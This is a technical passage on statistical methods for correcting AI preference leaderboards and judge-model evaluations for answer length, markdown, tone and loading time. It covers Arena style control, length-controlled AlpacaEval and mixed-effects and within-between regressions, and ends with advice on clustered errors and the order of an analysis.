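LMSYS calculates each difference as (A − B)/(A + B), where A and B are the two answers' counts of a feature such as tokens or headings. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), this is −20/1,020, or −0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it is −20/60, or −0.33. Both gaps are 20 tokens, but a reader would hardly notice the first. The fraction works less well for counts that are often zero. One heading against none gives 1, and so does ten against none. If neither answer has a heading, the fraction is 0/0 and the analyst has to set it to 0.

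LMSYS then rescales the features so that their coefficients are comparable.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is a standard deviation, a length coefficient of 0.249 means that a one-unit increase in length raises an answer's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 56%. The same increase in lists raises it only to 51%. Without length in the regression, lists seem to matter more than three times as much, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

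*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French leaderboard, uses a rating scale on which multiplying a coefficient by 400/ln 10 converts it to points. The length coefficient equals 43 points, enough to reorder models with similar ratings. The next table shows some of the 2024 ranks, which allow ties.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
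| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May version) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro rises in the ranking if the regression controls for length, falls if it controls for markdown, and stays where it was if it controls for both. An analyst who chose the controls after looking at the ranking could get any of these three results.

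The coefficients come mostly from variation within each model. A model's estimated strength absorbs any advantage that all its answers share, so the length coefficient comes from contests in which a model's answer is longer or shorter than usual compared with its opponent's. The regression then applies that coefficient to the average length differences between models. This is reasonable if length has the same effect within models as between them, which the regression assumes but doesn't test.

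### Later versions of style control

Any list of features to control for will leave some out. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a language model sorted into five classes from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.043 for a negative tone, and close to zero for emojis, at −0.004. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose.

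The same data show why one coefficient per feature can be too few. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because some users ask for abuse, with prompts like "Roast me". The effect of tone depends on the task, but a single coefficient averages over tasks. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), style also had different effects on answers based on web searches, so in August 2025 Arena went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model as the default for its search leaderboard.

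Style control has been the default view of Arena's main leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same four features for its own ratings. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without the correction. In May 2026 it added columns for two biases unrelated to layout. In votes collected during ordinary chats, people favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier turns.

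The 2024 coefficients are a poor substitute for new estimates. *RSI Arena* estimated the length coefficient separately for two stages of its voting and got 0.169 (95% interval −0.036 to 0.370) and 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559). Both intervals include Arena's 0.249, but the first also includes zero. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found fairly stable coefficients between April and July 2025, using many more votes. All these figures describe human voters, and a judge model's coefficients may be quite different. Researchers can estimate their own with the public code described in LMArena's *arena rank*, which accepts extra features.

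### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval needs a different model because its judge compares every answer with one fixed baseline. Dubois and colleagues predict the verdict from three terms:

log-odds that model *m* beats baseline *b* = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The θ term is the general difference in strength. The last term allows for differences between instructions. In it, γ_x measures how difficult instruction *x* is for the baseline, and the ψ terms measure how strongly that difficulty affects each model. The tanh flattens large differences in length. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76 and three becomes 0.995, so extra length beyond three standard deviations hardly counts.

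The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted chance of winning across all instructions, with the length term set to zero. Suppose a model has a θ advantage of 0.2 and a φ of 0.6, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring the instruction term, its log-odds of winning are 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.66, which gives a win rate of 66%. Without the length term, its log-odds are 0.2 and its win rate is 55%.

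Each model has its own φ, which again comes from variation among that model's answers. Fitting each model separately also means that adding a new one doesn't change the old scores.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking six models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. The correction removed nearly all of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from giving more detail, but it worked unevenly on other models. Each cell in the table shows the raw win rate, then the length-controlled one.

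| Model | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%; 23.0% | 18.3%; 23.7% | 24.6%; 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4%; 21.6% | 15.8%; 30.2% | 23.2%; 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%; 18.2% | 15.7%; 25.3% | 24.4%; 30.3% |

For Mixtral, the instruction no longer matters. For the other two models in the table, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrinks by only about 40% in log-odds. The remaining gap might reflect length bias that the regression missed or the value of the extra detail. The test does not distinguish between these because it counts any remaining gap as a fault.

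The other main evidence is that the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is an aggregate correlation, with one point for each of 38 models. The models on AlpacaEval's leaderboard had win rates from 2% to 50%, and a wide range makes a high correlation easy to reach. Two cruder corrections gave correlations of 0.95 and 0.96. The result supports using the corrected scores to rank very different models, but it is weak evidence that the correction gets single verdicts right or would correctly order six strategies for the same model.

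Voters on Arena, the benchmark in this test, also prefer longer answers, and Arena did not yet correct for this when the AlpacaEval study came out. Correcting the judge's verdicts for length still brought the ranking closer to Arena's, which suggests that the judge favored longer answers more strongly than the voters did.

### Loading time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) applies style control to votes collected inside a chat application. Answers won 20% of comparisons when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative and 67% when they were 2,000 tokens longer. Users could also declare a tie. The regression controls for length, the number of markdown elements, each answer's loading time, and whether the user was already talking to one of the two models.

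| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Users tended to prefer slower answers. Scale AI suggests that they associate a longer wait with more thought, but also that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. One possible factor is the model's reasoning before it answers, which makes the answer take longer to load. Controlling for loading time may therefore remove part of the benefit of that reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking falls from second to seventh under this control alone.

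The three leaderboards also measure length differently. The next table compares their measures for three pairs of answers, assuming a standard deviation of 200 tokens for the tanh column.

| Lengths in tokens | Plain difference (Showdown) | (A − B)/(A + B) (Arena) | tanh (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 520 | −20 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 20 and 40 | −20 | −0.33 | −0.10 |
| 500 and 1,000 | −500 | −0.33 | −0.99 |

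Arena's measure treats the last two pairs as equally different, while the other two measures treat the first two pairs that way. None of the three measures is right for every judge. If a strategy's advantage at equal length depends on which measure the researcher picks, the data alone do not determine that advantage.

### Mixed-effects models

Style control estimates one weight per feature for the whole data set. A mixed-effects model can also let the weights and the baseline chances of winning vary by group, such as by language model or subject. The shared weights are called fixed effects, and the group deviations are called random effects. The mixed-effects model treats the deviations as draws from a bell curve, which pulls the estimates for groups with little data towards the average.

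Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, used this method to test whether citations in answers to scientific questions influence preferences. Answers with more citations may also be longer or say more, so a plain correlation would mix these effects with the effect of the citations. The main data set, SciArena, has 12,249 comparisons between answers from 23 models, with votes by 102 researchers. Four judge models assessed the same pairs in both orders.

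The regression has five predictors, each the difference between the two answers in standard deviations:

log-odds that A wins = *b*₁ × citation diversity + *b*₂ × citation count + *b*₃ × citation age + *b*₄ × length + *b*₅ × unique content + random effects

Diversity is the entropy, in bits, of the sources an answer cites. Four citations to four different papers score 2, and four citations to the same paper score 0, so answers with the same number of citations can differ in diversity. Unique content is a language model's estimate of the share of an answer's meaning that the other answer does not cover. The random effects account for differences between models and let the weights vary by model pair, question subject, and question type.

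The table shows how many percentage points a one-standard-deviation increase adds to the chance of winning. Citation age had no clear effect on anyone.

| Predictor | People | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Citation count | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4 | −0.4 | −12.8 |
| Length | −1.2 | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0 |
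| Unique content | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

With the other features held equal, people showed no reliable preference for longer answers (the interval for their length coefficient runs from −3.4 to +1.0), while three of the judges clearly preferred them. Telling the judges to ignore length changed at most 3% of their verdicts, so the correction would still have been necessary with a better prompt.

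On a second data set, ResearchQA, the length coefficient for human annotators was +21.4. Hou and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in the annotators, data collection and the answers compared. The regression may also contribute. All 169 comparisons in ResearchQA are between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression has no term for which model wrote which answer. If one model's answers are both longer and better, the length coefficient will also reflect the difference in quality. Adding a column with +1 when GPT-4.1 mini wrote answer A and −1 when it wrote answer B would test this.

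### Separating the two levels

Comparing strategies involves the same problem. A single coefficient for length can mix two relationships: strategies with longer answers may win more, and longer answers to the same instruction may win more. To separate them, the researcher splits each response's length into its strategy's average and its own distance from that average:

score = *a* + *b*_W × (response length − strategy mean) + *b*_B × strategy mean + strategy effect + task effect + error

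The within coefficient, *b*_W, is the expected change in score when a response is one word longer than the average for its strategy. The between coefficient, *b*_B, is the expected difference in score between two strategies whose average lengths differ by one word.

The strategy effect has to be a random effect here. If every strategy had its own column, those columns would absorb all the differences between strategies, leaving nothing from which to estimate *b*_B.

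In the invented experiment with three strategies and four tasks, *b*_B is 0.40 per 100 words, so a strategy whose answers are 100 words longer has a win rate 40 points higher. Without task effects, *b*_W is only 0.015. Adding task effects raises it to 0.15, because differences between tasks no longer lower the estimate. But this estimate has a standard error of 0.67, so twelve responses are too few to tell whether the two coefficients differ.

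*Play Favorites (2025)* applies a similar idea to tasks. It measures each answer's length relative to the average for the same prompt and estimates a separate length coefficient for each judge. This keeps differences in length between tasks from being counted as differences between answers, but it doesn't separate the aggregate and per-instance levels, since a strategy that always produces longer answers will still be above average on every prompt.

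With enough data, the difference between the coefficients helps to explain an aggregate correlation.

| Result | A plausible reading |
|---|---|
| *b*_B and *b*_W are positive and similar | Length, or something that always comes with it, could explain why the longer strategies win |
| *b*_B is much larger than *b*_W | The longer strategies have some other advantage, such as better reasoning |
| *b*_W is positive and *b*_B is near zero | The judge may reward length, but the longer strategies are worse in other ways |
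| *b*_B is positive and *b*_W is negative | The longer strategies win despite their length |

These readings assume that *b*_W measures the effect of length itself, which may not be true. If the model writes more when its answer is poor, for example, *b*_W would be too low. With few responses per strategy, chance variation in the observed strategy means also pulls *b*_B towards *b*_W and makes the two levels look more alike than they are.

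Most judged experiments record verdicts on pairs, not scores. For responses *i* and *j* to the same task, with lengths *L*ᵢ and *L*ⱼ and strategy means *M*ᵢ and *M*ⱼ, the model becomes

log-odds that *i* beats *j* = *b*_W × [(*L*ᵢ − *M*ᵢ) − (*L*ⱼ − *M*ⱼ)] + *b*_B × (*M*ᵢ − *M*ⱼ) + *u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ + position effect

where *u* is the strategy effect. The task effect drops out because both responses share the task. On Task 3 of the invented experiment, the "solve step by step" answer has 340 words and the "answer directly" answer has 140. The strategy means are 220 and 100, so 120 of the 200 extra words belong to the strategies and 80 to these particular responses.

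Style control is another way to write the same model. The coefficient on the plain length difference is then *b*_W, and each strategy's adjusted strength equals (*b*_B − *b*_W) × its mean length, plus *u*. A researcher who has fitted style control with length entered as a plain difference can therefore plot the adjusted strengths against mean length. If adjusted strength rises with mean length, strategies with longer outputs have an advantage that the within-strategy effect of length doesn't explain.

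### Why sixty responses are not sixty points

Ordinary standard errors treat every response as independent, although many share a strategy or a task. For a quantity that belongs to the strategy, such as its mean length, the effective number of observations is roughly

*N* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

where *N* is the total number of responses, *n* the number per strategy and ρ the correlation between scores under the same strategy. With six strategies and ten responses each, a ρ of 0.1 reduces 60 responses to about 32. If every response just carries its strategy's score, ρ is 1 and the effective number is 6.

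Comparing more pairs doesn't solve this. Sixty responses yield 150 comparisons between strategies on the same task, or 300 verdicts if each pair is judged in both orders. But each response appears in ten of those verdicts, so an unusually bad one loses repeatedly.

Clustered standard errors take such links into account. The usual formula squares each row's contribution to the error and adds up the squares. The clustered version first adds up the contributions within each group, so errors that point the same way count for more. A response belongs to both a strategy and a task, which calls for clustering in two directions:

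variance = variance clustered by strategy + variance clustered by task − variance clustered by strategy and task together

The subtraction avoids counting each response's own error twice. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect LLM verdicts, found that test items accounted for 6.6% of the variance and the 12 models for 2.6%, so the less obvious grouping can matter more. The study's main results held with errors clustered by item.

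Effects can also vary between groups. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested whether ten judges scored their own selections higher. When the analysis allowed the size of this preference to differ between judges, the average estimates didn't change, but their margins of error widened and none remained significant. In an experiment on strategies, the effect of length may differ by strategy. If it does, a model that assumes one common effect will overstate the precision of its estimate.

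Clustering needs many groups, and with only six strategies the standard errors are usually too small. For claims about strategies in general, a permutation test over the 720 possible orders is safer. A researcher who only wants to compare these six strategies can resample whole tasks, keeping all the responses and verdicts for a task together. The interval shows how much the result might change with other tasks of the same kind, but not with other strategies.

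### Where adjustment fails

Suppose every "solve step by step" answer has a numbered list, no "answer directly" answer has one, and the step-by-step answers win 88% of the comparisons between them. The log-odds of a win are about 2. The regression's predictions are the same whether that 2 is assigned to the strategy, to the list, or split between them. More data of the same kind would not separate the two effects. That would require some step-by-step answers without lists, some direct answers with them, or suitable comparisons with other strategies.

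Many programs still return an answer in this situation because they penalize large coefficients, which selects one of the possible splits. Dubois and colleagues deliberately use such a penalty to limit how much the regression can attribute to length. This is a sensible defense against artificially shortened answers, but the resulting split depends on a rule for assigning credit and isn't evidence of what the judge rewarded.

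Strategies rarely differ so much in length that their ranges don't overlap, but it can happen. If direct answers have 100 to 150 words and step-by-step answers have 300 to 400, the regression estimates the effect of a few extra words within each strategy and extrapolates it across a gap with no data. A judge may prefer longer answers only up to a point, and a straight line would not capture that.

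The regression also omits anything the researcher didn't measure. Arena's 2024 version could not have shown that a cheerful tone wins votes. When an unmeasured feature is part of quality, the correction can underrate a better answer. Hou and colleagues tried to limit this problem by controlling for unique content, but their measure only estimates how much the other answer leaves out, not whether the extra content is correct or useful.

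### An order for the analysis

Most of these problems are easier to spot if the researcher looks at the data before fitting anything. One workable order is the following:

1. Choose the format features and the way to measure them before looking at the verdicts. Then tabulate each feature by strategy, with its range as well as its average. If two strategies don't overlap on a feature, say so and don't report an adjusted comparison between them on that basis.
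2. Report the aggregate, pooled and within-strategy correlations between format and preference, each with an interval and its number of strategies, tasks and responses. State whether each response had its own verdict. If not, leave out the within-strategy correlation, which is undefined, and don't treat the pooled one as separate evidence.
3. Recalculate the aggregate correlation with each strategy left out in turn, and plot the averages. If one strategy produces most of the correlation, describe the result as a comparison between that strategy and the rest.
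4. Fit the model of the verdicts without format and then with it, on the same comparisons. Add the within-between split if there are enough strategies, and try at least one other measure of length.
5. State which effect the conclusion is about. The model without format describes the total effect, and the model with format estimates the direct effect. Neither shows that the answers are more accurate.

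Suppose that "solve step by step" beats "answer directly" in 71% of comparisons, with an interval from 63% to 78%. When the analysis controls for length, the estimate falls to 57%, with an interval from 46% to 68%. The researcher can report that the instruction raises the win rate with this judge on tasks like these. But the second interval includes both 50% and 68%, so she can't claim that the instruction would still win at equal length or that length explains the whole advantage.
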